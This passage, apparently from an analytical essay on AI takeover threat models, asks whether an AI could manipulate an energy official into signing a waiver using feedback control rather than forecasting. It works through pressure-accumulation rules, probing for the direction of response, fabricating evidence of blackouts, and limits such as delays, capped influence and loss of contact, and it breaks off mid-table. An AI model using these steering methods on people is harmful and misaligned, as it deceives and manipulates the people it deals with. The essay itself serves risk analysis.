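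A real conversation could be easier or harder to forecast than a questionnaire. It could be easier because the AI's own message narrows down what the official is likely to say next, and because some of what changed over the four weeks may have had causes that a well-informed observer could see, such as a bad night's sleep. It could be harder because the official may be trying to work out the AI's intentions, whereas people who answer a survey are not trying to work out the questioner's.

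### Forecasting the next choice

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model of the same name on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, then tested it on participants it had not seen. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for specialised models from cognitive science. This is an improvement, but it is far from certainty, even though most of the tasks offered only a few options.

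Before each forecast, Centaur also received the person's real choices up to that point. A scripted plan has to build each forecast on earlier forecasts instead. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own output in three kinds of experiment and found that it behaved much like people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, repeated one of those experiments, added two others, and found large differences from human behaviour in all three.

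Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task in which a player chooses repeatedly between two options. One pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. People usually notice and switch after several rounds. When Centaur was given the earlier choices of a simulated learner, it predicted the next choice better than the language model it was built from. When it made the choices itself, continuing from its own earlier ones, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched.

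For example, suppose a forecaster always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice. It will be right on most rounds, because people rarely switch. When the player does switch, the forecaster is wrong once and then predicts the new choice. But if it has to predict all 100 rounds in advance, it will repeat the first choice to the end and miss the switch. A forecaster can therefore predict the next step well and still predict the whole sequence badly. This is a problem for an AI that has to write all its messages in advance, but an AI that reads each reply before writing again only needs to predict the next step.

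### From unpredictable to impossible to manipulate

Even if the sceptics are right that nobody can forecast the official's replies a week ahead, a superintelligence might still be able to manipulate the official reliably. AI Impacts argues that if nobody can emulate a brain, a superintelligence could not choose its messages by testing them on an emulation of the person. That is a good objection to this method, but it applies to all manipulation only if manipulation has to follow a script.

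Some of the sceptics' statements are more cautious. *Chaos in Humans* grants that unpredictable people "might still be controllable" by someone who corrects each deviation before it grows too large. It concludes that nobody can control a brain completely, but getting someone to sign a waiver takes much less than complete control.

The signature is also easier to forecast than the conversation that leads to it. In the LessWrong thread on Heninger and Johnson's post, one commenter accepts that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but says that such a forecast "would be a crazy thing to expect anyway". If many different conversations end in a signature, the AI can succeed even if it is wrong about most of the details, such as which words the official will use or whether they will sign on Wednesday or Thursday.

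*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos would also show that humans can't plan, even though they do plan. Similarly, con artists take people's money without being able to forecast a victim's week. But they fail with most of the people they approach, so their success is better evidence that manipulation without forecasts is possible than that it is reliable.

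The sceptics' premise does hold when the AI has a single message, sees no reply and gets no second try, as with the official who reads one email before boarding a flight. Suppose half of such officials worry mainly about personal liability and half about blackouts. A message that addresses an official's main worry gets a signature 50% of the time, and the other message gets one 10% of the time. An AI that knows nothing about the official succeeds 30% of the time. If it identifies the main worry with 57% accuracy, like the digital twins above, it succeeds 33% of the time. With 79% accuracy it succeeds about 42% of the time, and with perfect accuracy 50%.

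In this example, better forecasts help, but even a perfect forecast of the official's main worry gives the AI only a 50% chance of persuading the official, because neither message is very persuasive. Forecasting matters only because the two groups respond to different messages. If one message worked on nearly everyone, the AI could send it without knowing anything about the official.

The premise also holds for longer plans if the AI can't see what happens after the first step. The confined AI is in this position in the story about a single remark that leads to catastrophe.

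## The case that feedback can replace forecasting

People who think feedback can replace forecasting can accept most of the evidence that individuals are hard to predict, but they deny that a manipulator in continuing contact with someone needs to predict that person accurately. Their argument starts with simple machines that reach a target while measuring almost nothing about the forces that push them away from it.

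### A thermostat and the weather

Someone who wants to keep a room at about 20 degrees all winter could use the weather forecast to work out how much heating each day will need, then program a timer for the whole season. This scripted plan will overheat the room on an unexpectedly sunny afternoon and leave it cold whenever a window is open.

A thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above 21. It needs no sensor for sunshine, wind or open windows, because the remedy for a cold room is the same whatever the cause. Similarly, a car's cruise control measures the car's speed but not the slope of the road or the headwind, and opens the throttle further when the car slows down.

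To build a thermostat, an engineer still has to know what the heater does. The heating must come on when the room is too cold, and the heater must be powerful enough for the climate. But the engineer doesn't need to forecast next month's weather.

### A worked example

The same method can be applied to a simple model of the energy official. Let *y* be the official's position on the waiver, on a scale where 10 means signing it. Let *u* be the amount of pressure the AI applies, and let *g* be the gain, which is how far the official moves for each unit of pressure. Everything else that affects the official, such as temperament, colleagues' opinions and the morning's news, goes into a single number *d*. Then

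*y* = *g* × *u* + *d*.

The AI wants *y* to reach 10. It believes that *g* = 2 and *d* = 0, but actually *g* = 1 and *d* = −3, so the official responds half as strongly as the AI expects and starts out opposed. Under a scripted plan, the AI applies a pressure of 5, since 2 × 5 = 10. The official ends up at 1 × 5 − 3 = 2, which is 8 short of the target.

Under feedback steering, the AI starts with the same mistaken beliefs and the same pressure of 5, but after each reply it measures the remaining error, 10 − *y*, and adds half of it to the pressure.

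| Round | Pressure *u* | Position *y* | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The error halves every round, and the AI never learns the value of *d*. To see why, let *k* be the fraction of the error that the AI adds each time, here 0.5. If the error in one round is *e*, the AI raises the pressure by *k* × *e*, which moves the official by *g* × *k* × *e*. The next error is therefore

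*e* − *g* × *k* × *e* = (1 − *kg*) × *e*.

The number *d* affects the size of the first error, but not whether the error shrinks. Each round multiplies the error by (1 − *kg*), so it shrinks towards zero when *kg* is between 0 and 2. If *kg* is between 0 and 1, the official approaches the target steadily. If it is between 1 and 2, the AI overshoots each time, but by less and less. Outside the range from 0 to 2, the error grows.

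With *k* = 0.5, the rule works for any gain between 0 and 4. Under the scripted plan, even if the AI knew *d* exactly, it would have to know *g* to within about 4% to land within 0.5 of the target in one attempt. Feedback works with a much worse estimate, but it takes time. Cutting the error to a sixteenth takes four corrections when *kg* is 0.5 and 27 when *kg* is 0.1, which could be too many to make before Friday.

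### When the person keeps changing

The official's circumstances may also change during the week. Suppose colleagues turn steadily against the waiver, so that *d* falls by 1 between messages. A scripted plan loses 1 point every round, so it has lost 10 points after ten rounds. Under feedback, the drift adds 1 to the error each round and the correction then removes half of the error. The error settles at 2, where each correction removes the 1 point that the drift adds, however long the drift continues.

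Random changes give a similar result. If *d* moves up or down unpredictably by a typical amount *s* each round, the typical error of a scripted plan grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching 5*s* after 25 rounds. With *kg* = 0.5, the typical error under feedback is at most about 1.15*s* after the early rounds. The error under feedback therefore depends on how far the official drifts between two messages, not over a month.

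*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) reaches a related conclusion in economics. It models a decision-maker who repeatedly adjusts to a changing environment, and finds that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones. Short-run predictability can be much more important than long-run predictability, even when long-run uncertainty is large and adjustments are costly. The American Economic Association gives the example of farmers, who need a reliable forecast for the season because they can't change their crop if the weather turns out badly. A planner who can revise decisions as news arrives needs that forecast less. Similarly, an AI that can send only one email needs a more accurate prediction of its reader than an AI that can adjust over a long exchange.

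Feedback does need continued contact. In the example, if the AI stops applying pressure after the fifth round, the official's position falls back to −3. The equation is also only an illustration, since nobody has measured a gain for officials and real people may not respond linearly to pressure.

### Controllers that tune themselves

The feedback rule fails if the AI chooses *k* badly. *Adaptive control* reduces this risk by adjusting the controller while it runs. Engineers developed it partly for aircraft, which respond differently to the controls at different speeds and altitudes. A setting that suits low, slow flight may be dangerous in fast flight.

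In the worked example, the AI raised the pressure from 5 to 9 between the first and second rounds, and the official moved from 2 to 6. Four units of pressure moved the official four points, so the AI can estimate that the gain is 1, not 2. The remaining error is 4, so it adds 4 more units, and the official reaches 10 in the third round. The AI can also calculate that *d* is −3.

Real measurements would be less exact. If the AI misjudges each of the official's positions by up to half a point, its estimate of the gain could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25. But if it sets *k* to 1 divided by the estimate, *kg* will be between 0.8 and 1.33, and the error will still shrink. A rough estimate is enough because the AI can correct the result.

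An adaptive controller still does some individual prediction, because it builds a model of the particular person. But it builds that model from the person's responses during the exchange, not from information collected beforehand, and the model only has to be good enough to choose the next step.

*Extremum seeking* is useful for maximizing a quantity when the target value is unknown. The controller makes small changes to a setting in both directions, compares the results, and moves in the better direction. Many solar panels use a simple version of this. Their electronics raise or lower the voltage slightly and keep going if the power output rises. They can find the best setting as clouds pass without forecasting the clouds.

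Suppose the AI wants to keep the official engaged, and engagement depends on how technical its messages are, on a scale from 0 to 10. Engagement is 50 − (*u* − 6)², where *u* is now the technical level. The best level is therefore 6, but the AI doesn't know this. It starts at level 2 and tries 1.5 and 2.5, which score 29.75 and 37.75. The score rises by 8 over one unit, so the AI moves up by a quarter of that, to level 4. The same test there shows a rise of 4, so the AI moves to level 5, then 5.5, then 5.75. It gets close to the best level after eight test messages, without predicting what the official will say.

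The method has to start at a level where changing the level visibly changes engagement. If engagement is equally low at levels 1.5 and 2.5, the comparison doesn't show which way to move. If engagement has two peaks, the AI may settle on the lower one. Eight test messages are also a lot to send to a busy official.

### Steering a chaotic system

The examples so far involve well-behaved systems, while Heninger and Johnson's objection concerns chaotic ones, where small errors grow exponentially. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that feedback can hold a chaotic system on a chosen path even though its long-run behaviour is impossible to forecast. They start from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many *unstable periodic orbits*. These are paths that the system would repeat forever if it were exactly on one, but that it leaves after the slightest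 disturbance. Similarly, a broom balanced upright on someone's palm could stay there in principle, but in practice it falls unless the person keeps moving their hand.

The method has four steps:

1. Record how the system behaves when left alone, and use the record to find some of its unstable orbits.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best result, and measure how quickly the system leaves it and how a small change in some adjustable setting moves it.
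3. Wait. A chaotic system wanders close to every part of its usual range sooner or later, so it will eventually pass near the chosen orbit.
4. When it does, change the setting slightly so that the system's next pass lands on a course that leads back to the orbit. Measure again and repeat.

None of these steps requires the equations that govern the system. A record of one measured quantity can be enough.

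A simple model of an insect population shows how quickly small deviations can grow. In the model, *x* is this year's population as a share of the most the habitat could hold, and next year's share is *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *r* is the growth rate. When *r* is 3.9, the population is chaotic. It has an equilibrium at about 0.7436, where it would stay forever, but any small deviation from that value almost doubles every year. A deviation of 0.0001 grows to about 0.06 in ten years.

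Suppose a count shows that the population is 0.01 too high. Left alone, it will be 0.019 too low next year. If the habitat's manager raises *r* to 4.0 for that year, the population will be only 0.0008 too low. The following year, the manager will need to change *r* by less than 0.01. Nobody with an ordinary insect count could predict the uncontrolled population thirty years ahead, but the manager can predict that the controlled population will be about 0.74.

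Ott and colleagues also calculated that halving the largest change the controller can make more than doubles the average wait for the system to come close enough to the chosen point to be controlled. Random noise is harmless if it is always small. An occasional large shock, however, pushes the system away from the point, and it moves chaotically until the controller can stabilize it again. In their simulations, the system stayed near the point most of the time, with bursts of chaos that became rarer as the noise fell.

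Experimenters have since made the method work on physical systems. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006), an encyclopedia article with the same title as the original paper, lists mechanical devices, lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue. It also describes how chaos can make steering easier. In the early 1980s, NASA wanted to send a spacecraft to a comet and used an old probe that was already in space with a little fuel left. The pull of the Earth and the Moon made the probe's motion chaotic, so small pushes at the right moments had large effects, and it reached the comet in 1985. This mission is weaker evidence for the feedback reply than the laboratory experiments, because NASA could calculate the probe's path from well-known laws of gravity.

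### What this does to the chaos argument

Heninger and Johnson's conclusion that unpredictable people would be harder to control in the long term does not follow from chaos alone. A controller that measures a chaotic system at every step can hold it in place indefinitely, even though the system may be unpredictable beyond a few steps when uncontrolled. The forecasting horizon limits how long the controller can go between measurements, but not how long control can last.

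A commenter on AI Impacts' pinball analysis generalises this by treating speed, accuracy of prediction and strength of intervention as substitutes. A controller that reacts very quickly can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions. The commenter's example is a tokamak, a machine that confines extremely hot gas in a magnetic field for nuclear fusion. The gas is turbulent and would escape within milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple control systems keep it in place.

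According to AI Impacts, controlling a person this way would require signals of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies. Complete control of a brain would require more than one signal a second, some of them microscopic and inside the skull. An AI that exchanges emails with the official can't send signals like these.

But an opinion about a waiver may change much more slowly than the activity of neurons. AI Impacts allows that some level of the brain between molecules and behaviour may not be chaotic. Small-scale randomness would then average out at that level, and the remaining uncertainty would come mainly from the person's surroundings, which an outsider might influence. The repeated questionnaires in Ahn and colleagues' study also suggest slow change, since most of what distinguished one person's answers from the average was still there four weeks later. A message a day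 may be frequent enough if opinions drift over days or weeks, but it may not be if a passing mood decides whether the official signs.

The 1990 method uses only small changes, so it can only hold a system on paths that already exist within its normal behaviour. Ott and colleagues say they do not expect small changes to create very different paths. An AI using this method might wait until the official feels inclined to wave applications through and then prolong that mood, but the method would not help with an official who has never felt that way. The control of chaos therefore undermines the claim that unpredictable people can't be steered, but it does not show that they can be steered into any behaviour.

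### Feedback in human behaviour

The control engineer William Powers argued that feedback also explains how people act. His *perceptual control theory*, set out in the book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, holds that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to what they want to perceive. A driver who wants to see the car in the middle of the lane turns the wheel until the car appears there. On this view, people's actions depend on the gap between what they perceive and what they want to perceive, so a stimulus does not simply trigger a response.

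Richard Kennaway used Powers's theory on the forum LessWrong to argue that success does not require prediction. In one of his examples, a mark drifts at random across a computer screen, and the player moves a mouse to keep it next to a fixed mark. The player can't forecast the drift and can't see it directly, only the combined effect of the drift and their own movements. But when Kennaway tried the task, the correlation between the mouse's position and the hidden drift was −0.987, where −1 would mean that the mouse cancelled the drift perfectly.

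Another example is Kennaway's simulated six-legged robot, which runs on 44 simple controllers that work like cruise control. It walks over uneven ground, resists a wind that it cannot sense, and reaches food by following differences in scent. It has no map and plans no route, though people who watch it often assume that it does. The robot shows that behaviour can look carefully planned without any planning. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, because people, unlike the ground, can argue back.

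Critics of Kennaway reply that these devices depend on a model after all, because a designer or evolution had to choose rules that suit the environment. Kennaway agrees that the designer has a model but says that the controller works without containing it. For manipulation, the designer needs general knowledge about people, such as that most officials dislike being blamed, rather than a forecast of what this official will say on Thursday. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing will have a lot of this general knowledge.

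Powers's theory also suggests how a manipulator could use a person's own feedback. In Kennaway's example, a thermostat is set to keep a room between 20 and 21 degrees, but a candle beside it makes the sensor read five degrees too high. The thermostat keeps its reading between 20 and 21 while the room cools to between 15 and 16. Similarly, if the official wants to avoid blackouts and the AI invents evidence that one is likely, the official may sign the waiver to reduce the apparent risk. The AI would need to know what the official is trying to protect, but not how the official would protect it.

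Most psychologists have not adopted Powers's theory. Its clearest successes are in tasks such as steering and tracking, where researchers can measure what the person is trying to hold steady. It is much less certain whether the theory describes how someone forms an opinion about a regulation. If it does, the official is a controller too, and may push back against the AI's pressure.

### One turn at a time

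In its strongest form, the argument is that conversation is close to ideal for feedback. Each reply is a new measurement, and it can tell the AI more than the single number a thermostat receives, because the official may explain why the last message failed. The AI can find out how the official will react to a message by sending it and reading the answer, without emulating the official's brain. It only has to choose a next step that is more likely to help than to harm, which doesn't require foreseeing the whole conversation.

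The scripted plan in the earlier example had six messages, and the AI forecast each reply correctly 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the AI must settle six points with the official in order, and that each message has a fixed chance of settling the current point. One failure ruins the scripted plan, but an AI that uses feedback can notice the failure and try again.

| Chance that each message works | Script of six messages | Feedback, ten turns | Feedback, twenty turns |
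|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 2% | 38% | 98% |

An AI with twenty turns whose messages work only half the time does far better than an AI that gets each message right 80% of the time but can't adjust. More turns make up for worse forecasts. The AI does need some ability to predict the next step, but it can keep control for twenty steps without forecasting all twenty, contrary to the commenter who held that no agent can control things further than it can predict them.

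These figures hold only if a failed message does no more than use up a turn, the official keeps replying, and some message would settle each point. Forecasting becomes more valuable again if a failed message can also end the conversation for good. With a 10% chance of that after each failure, even with unlimited turns the AI succeeds 86% of the time when its messages work 80% of the time, and 56% when they work half the time. Both success rates are still far higher than the script's, but the AI can no longer make up for poor predictions by talking for longer.

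## What a feedback manipulator must still know

In the worked example, the feedback rule brought the official close to signing although the AI never measured the official's temperament, colleagues or news. But the example also made assumptions that helped the AI. More pressure always moved the official towards signing, the AI could apply as much as it liked, every reply came promptly and showed the official's true position, and mistakes caused only delay. A critic could say that these assumptions amount to a model of the official, and a well-known theorem appears to support this.

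### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied a regulator that responds to a system to keep the outcome steady. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as outcomes become more varied. They proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

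To prove this, suppose that in some state the best regulator takes different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator would not be the best. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it could use just one of them without changing the entropy.

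Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. Suppose that on any given day the official worries about either liability or blackouts. A table pairing each worry with a message counts as a "model" of the official because it assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and call them unnecessarily complex. The theorem covers only the best possible regulator, whereas a manipulator may be content with a good one. Success in the theorem also means only that the outcome has low entropy, or is predictable, so an AI whose messages made the official refuse every time would score perfectly.

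Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly. Even without that assumption, the argument shows only that the best simple regulator acts as if it had first worked out the state. It need not do so internally. Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator does have to store a real model:

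- It must make the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to carry some of it forward.
- Storing information is costly, so it carries forward as little as it can.
- Later information can change the task, in enough ways that any difference in what the regulator believes about the system could affect the right decision.

Under these conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states.

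The two kinds of manipulation in this debate differ on the fourth condition. An AI that wants only the waiver signed can keep a note that the official fears liability and forget the rest. The strong steerability claim is that an AI could get the official to do nearly anything on request. That requires a much fuller model of the official, because the AI can't know in advance which facts will matter.

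*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader version of the good regulator theorem. If a system can keep itself or its surroundings within an acceptable range, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so an observer can credit it with the unchanging belief that the door is in a state where a doorstop will hold it. The theorem covers both the doorstop and a detective whose beliefs change with the evidence, so it does not establish how much a manipulator has to know.

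Conant and Ashby make a stronger argument for forecasting. They call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error must occur before it can act. A cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools, but cold air on the skin triggers a response before the blood temperature falls. Similarly, an AI that learned on Monday that the legal department would object on Wednesday could prepare the official in advance, while one that relied on feedback would have to repair the damage on Thursday.

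### The internal model principle

*The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) shows that, in linear systems, a controller that removes error completely, even when the system's properties change slightly, must use feedback and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) explains that feedback alone can make the error small, but only by reacting strongly to it.

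The worked example, where *y* = *g* × *u* + *d* with *g* = 1 and *d* = −3, already contains such a copy. If the AI had no memory and set the pressure *u* to half of the latest error, the official would settle at about 1.3, leaving an error of 8.7. A stronger reaction would leave a smaller error, but any reaction larger than the error would make the swings grow, so the official can't settle closer than 6.5 points from the target under a rule of this kind. The rule in the worked example instead *adds* half of the error to the existing pressure, which climbs to 13, with ten units to reach the target and three to cancel the official's opposition. The accumulated pressure is a crude internal model of a constant disturbance.

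When the official's position slipped by 1 point each round, this rule left a permanent error of 2. An AI could remove that error by adding one extra unit of pressure each round, but it would then need a model of that drift.

The principle is less restrictive when the manipulator only has to get close to its target. In the drifting case, an AI could aim for 12 and end up at 10 without modelling the drift. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) describes simple controllers that keep the error within a chosen margin without an internal model of the signal they follow. The principle also rests on demanding assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that one version assumes the controller ignores new readings for as long as the system is on target. A controller that has to keep correcting for random noise breaks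 that assumption, as does a manipulator dealing with a changeable person.

### Having enough moves

Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, also proposed the *law of requisite variety*. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

where *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) the variety of the regulator's responses, *K* the variety that the system absorbs by itself and *V*(*E*) the variety left in the outcome. These are logarithms, so subtracting them corresponds to dividing the numbers of possibilities. If the official might raise any of eight objections, each needing its own answer, and the AI has only four answers, at least two different outcomes remain possible.

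The variety that matters is the number of different effects the AI can produce, not the number of sentences it can write. If the official will sign only with a written indemnity from the legal department, asking in a thousand different ways will not get the signature.

The AI also needs a way to choose the right answer from those it has. Principia Cybernetica's shorter entry, *Law of Requisite Variety*, gives a second reading of the law, in which the available information limits how well a regulator can select its response. With eight answers and no information about the objection, the AI picks the right one an eighth of the time. Three informative yes-or-no replies are enough to identify the right answer, and the AI can get them during the conversation.

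Guo (2003) draws the same distinction for control systems generally, between information available beforehand and information that the system's behaviour reveals during control. The second kind has limits. In *A limit to the capability of feedback*, Zhang and Guo found that no feedback rule can stabilise every system in a class where the unknown response can change too steeply between nearby states. The worked example is far simpler, and changing its assumptions one at a time shows what a manipulator can learn during the manipulation.

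### Pushing in the wrong direction

Suppose that pressure makes the official more suspicious, so that *g* is −1. The AI starts with a pressure of 5, as before, and the official's position falls to −8, which is 18 short of the target. The rule adds 9 to the pressure, and the error grows to 27, then to 40.5 after the next correction. Each correction increases the error by half, because the AI responds to the error by adding pressure, which moves the official further from the target.

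Raising the pressure from 5 to 14 moved the official from −8 to −17, so the AI could work out that the gain is −1 and the right pressure is −13. That might mean dropping the subject or raising doubts about the waiver. But by then the AI has turned the official's mild opposition into much stronger opposition.

A smooth controller can work without knowing in advance which direction its actions push the system. Stephen Morse conjectured the opposite in 1983, and Roger Nussbaum disproved it the same year, according to Berger and colleagues' survey. Nussbaum (1983), in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*, introduced a controller that tries both directions. One version multiplies the error by *k*² cos *k*, where *k* grows as long as there is an error. As *k* grows, the multiplier swings between larger and larger positive and negative values. Once it has the right sign and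 enough strength, the error shrinks, *k* stops growing and the controller settles.

The search can produce large errors before it succeeds. In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, Fu and Barmish (1986) simulated a related controller on a system that started at 1 and had a target of 0. The system peaked at 300,000 before it came under control. That system is unstable when left alone, so the figure doesn't show how a person would react. But large early errors are typical of the method. Brogliato (1992) calls its early behaviour "quite violent", and *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) reports overshoot in almost every paper that uses the method.

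Fu and Barmish reduced the probing needed by assuming that the unknown system belongs to a known, bounded set, which a short list of controllers can cover. Their method tries each controller in turn, drops any that does not reduce the error fast enough, and keeps the first that does. Similarly, an AI that knew from experience that nearly all officials respond in one of four ways would usually try at most three wrong approaches before finding one that works. General knowledge about people can therefore replace much of the probing, even without a forecast of what any one person will do.

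Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, constructed a system in which direction does not matter, because a feedback rule and its exact reverse can both control it. They acknowledge that the system may look artificial, and it gives no reason to expect people to behave this way.

### Limited force

With the original gain of 1, the official reaches 10 only at a pressure of 13. If the AI can't apply more than 8, the official never gets past 5, however many rounds follow. The AI can see from the feedback that the official is 5 short, but it can't close the gap.

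Berger and colleagues warn in their survey that the guarantees of funnel control assume unlimited inputs. Nussbaum's method makes the same assumption, since its multiplier may have to become very large. The AI writing to the official can use only words, and the official will read only a few messages a day. People's responses probably also level off, so a tenth reassurance adds little to the ninth.

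Under the cap of 8, the AI can bring to 10 only officials whose *d* is 2 or higher, who already lean slightly towards signing. A better persuader might have a higher cap or get more movement from each unit of pressure, and so reach more people. The strong steerability claim is partly that a superintelligence could raise this limit far enough to include everyone. The mathematics of feedback doesn't support that, because feedback finds the right amount of pressure only if the AI can apply that much.

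### Late readings

The official may not react at once. A message about blackouts might have its full effect only after the official has talked to a colleague, and the AI may keep pushing in the meantime. The table shows the remaining error when the AI acts on the official's latest position and when it acts on the position from one round earlier. As before, *k* is the fraction of the error that the AI adds to the pressure.

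| Round | No delay, *k* = 0.5 | One-round delay, *k* = 0.5 | One-round delay, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2 | −8 |
| 6 | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −1 | 8 |

A negative error means the AI has pushed the official past the target. With a delay and *k* = 0.5, the AI overshoots by 2 and then recovers. With *k* = 1, which would reach the target in one correction if there were no delay, the official swings between 2 and 18 forever. A one-round delay halves the range of *kg* that works, from 0–2 to 0–1. With a three-round delay, even *k* = 0.5 produces growing swings.

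The AI can avoid this by making smaller corrections, but it then needs more rounds, and it has only until Friday. It also has to know roughly how long the delay is. Small effects that the designer leaves out of the model can matter even more when the AI also doesn't know which way its actions push the person. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) cites a proof that fast dynamics missing from the model can make Nussbaum's controller fail.

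### Words and intentions

The AI sees only what the official writes, which can differ from the official's real position. If politeness makes the official sound 3 points more favourable than they are, the feedback rule brings the position they express to 10 while their real position stops at 7. The AI sees no error, so it has no reason to continue.

A worse case is an official who says whatever will end the conversation. Each unit of pressure then moves the official's stated position by one point without changing their intention, so the AI gets an enthusiastic promise from someone whose real position is still −3. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study changed their preferred supplement without becoming more willing to spend money on it, which suggests that a gap between stated views and action is a realistic problem.

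More feedback of the same kind does not help, since the AI would only be checking words against more words. It needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as whether the official has asked the legal department for a form. The signature is the best evidence, but it comes too late for the AI to correct anything.

Random errors usually do less harm than a consistent bias, but they are a serious problem for a controller that searches for the right direction, because it keeps searching as long as any error remains. Fu and Barmish simulated a Nussbaum-type controller with a small, persistent measurement error and found that the error could destabilise the whole system. A manipulator that took every change of tone as a sign of failure might likewise abandon an approach that was working.

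### Probes that end the contact

So far, a wrong move has only delayed the AI or set it back. But the official can also stop replying. Suppose the AI has two approaches, one that works on this official and one that offends. The AI opens with its best guess, which is right with probability *p*. If the guess is wrong, the official breaks off contact with probability *h*, and otherwise the AI switches to the approach that works. Its chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*) × *h*.

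| Chance that the first guess is right | *h* = 0% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 50% | *h* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 100% | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 57% | 100% | 96% | 79% | 57% |
| 79% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 79% |

The 57% and 79% figures are the rough success rates worked out earlier for a present-day model and for a forecaster who knew everything stable about each person. They come from questionnaires, and nobody has tested whether forecasts of which approach would offend an official are as accurate. The following pattern holds whatever the exact figures are. Forecasting adds nothing when the manipulator can always try again after a mistake, and the value of a better forecast rises in proportion to the chance that a mistake ends the contact. If every mistake ends the contact, the manipulator gains nothing from feedback.

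An AI can reduce the risk by probing gently, but gentle probes reveal less. Suppose the official starts at −3 and the gain is either 1 or −1. The AI's reading of each position may be off by up to half a point, so a measured change may be off by up to a full point. To be sure of the direction, the AI must change the pressure by more than 1. If the official breaks off contact below −5, the AI can safely try 1.5, since the worst result is −4.5. If the official breaks off below −4, any probe large enough to make the AI sure of the direction might end the contact. The AI would then have to average several readings, if the official will provide them, or know the direction before it starts.

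### A target that learns

The worked example also assumed that the gain stays the same while the AI measures it. Suppose the official notices a pattern after the third message, when the official's position has reached 8, and the gain flips from 1 to −1. The fourth message raises the pressure to 12, and the official drops to −15, because all the pressure built up over the week now counts against the waiver. The AI was 2 points short of its target and is now 25 short. If it follows the same rule for the next message, it will be 37.5 short.

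The AI needs at least two readings to estimate the gain, and the gain must stay constant between them. If an official changes faster than that, the AI will base its corrections on an outdated estimate. The probing methods don't fully solve this problem. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator* cites a 2019 counterexample in which existing versions of Nussbaum's method fail when an unknown direction varies over time, and proposes a different kind of controller for such cases. Conant and Ashby draw a similar conclusion about their theorem, that if the system changes, the regulator needs a model that changes with it.

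The target's learning can also help the manipulator. An official who finds the first few messages accurate may trust later ones more, which raises the gain. Experiments are needed to test whether people who notice an attempt to influence them become harder to move.

### What feedback replaces

An AI that uses feedback doesn't need to know the disturbances or the exact gain, as it would with a scripted plan. Feedback can't so easily replace knowing the direction of the official's response. The AI can find that out by probing, but only if it has a signal it can trust and room to make mistakes. Feedback can also reveal the limit of what the AI can achieve, as when the official sticks at 5, but can't extend it. If the signal is misleading, the AI won't notice any error. Room to make mistakes depends more on the situation than on what the AI knows. The AI can sometimes get more room by approaching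 someone else, but not if only one official can sign.

The AI can know all of this without predicting what the official will say on Thursday. Direction is a yes-or-no fact about a person, and general knowledge of officials may often be enough to establish it. But if the official's first bad impression is final, the AI must get the direction right before it sends anything, and in that case the forecasting objection still applies.

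## Learning to steer someone whose preferences are unknown

An AI that knows nothing about the official's preferences can try different actions and watch how the official responds. Game theorists have calculated how many rounds it takes to learn to steer someone this way in simplified settings, and experimenters have tried it on people who make many small choices in a row.

### A leader and a follower

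Suppose the AI sends the official a report on one application each week, either a short summary or all the data. Before the report arrives, the official must decide whether to book an independent check or rely on the AI. The table shows what each outcome is worth, first to the AI and then to the official. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) uses the same numbers to introduce the problem.

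| | Official checks | Official relies on the AI |
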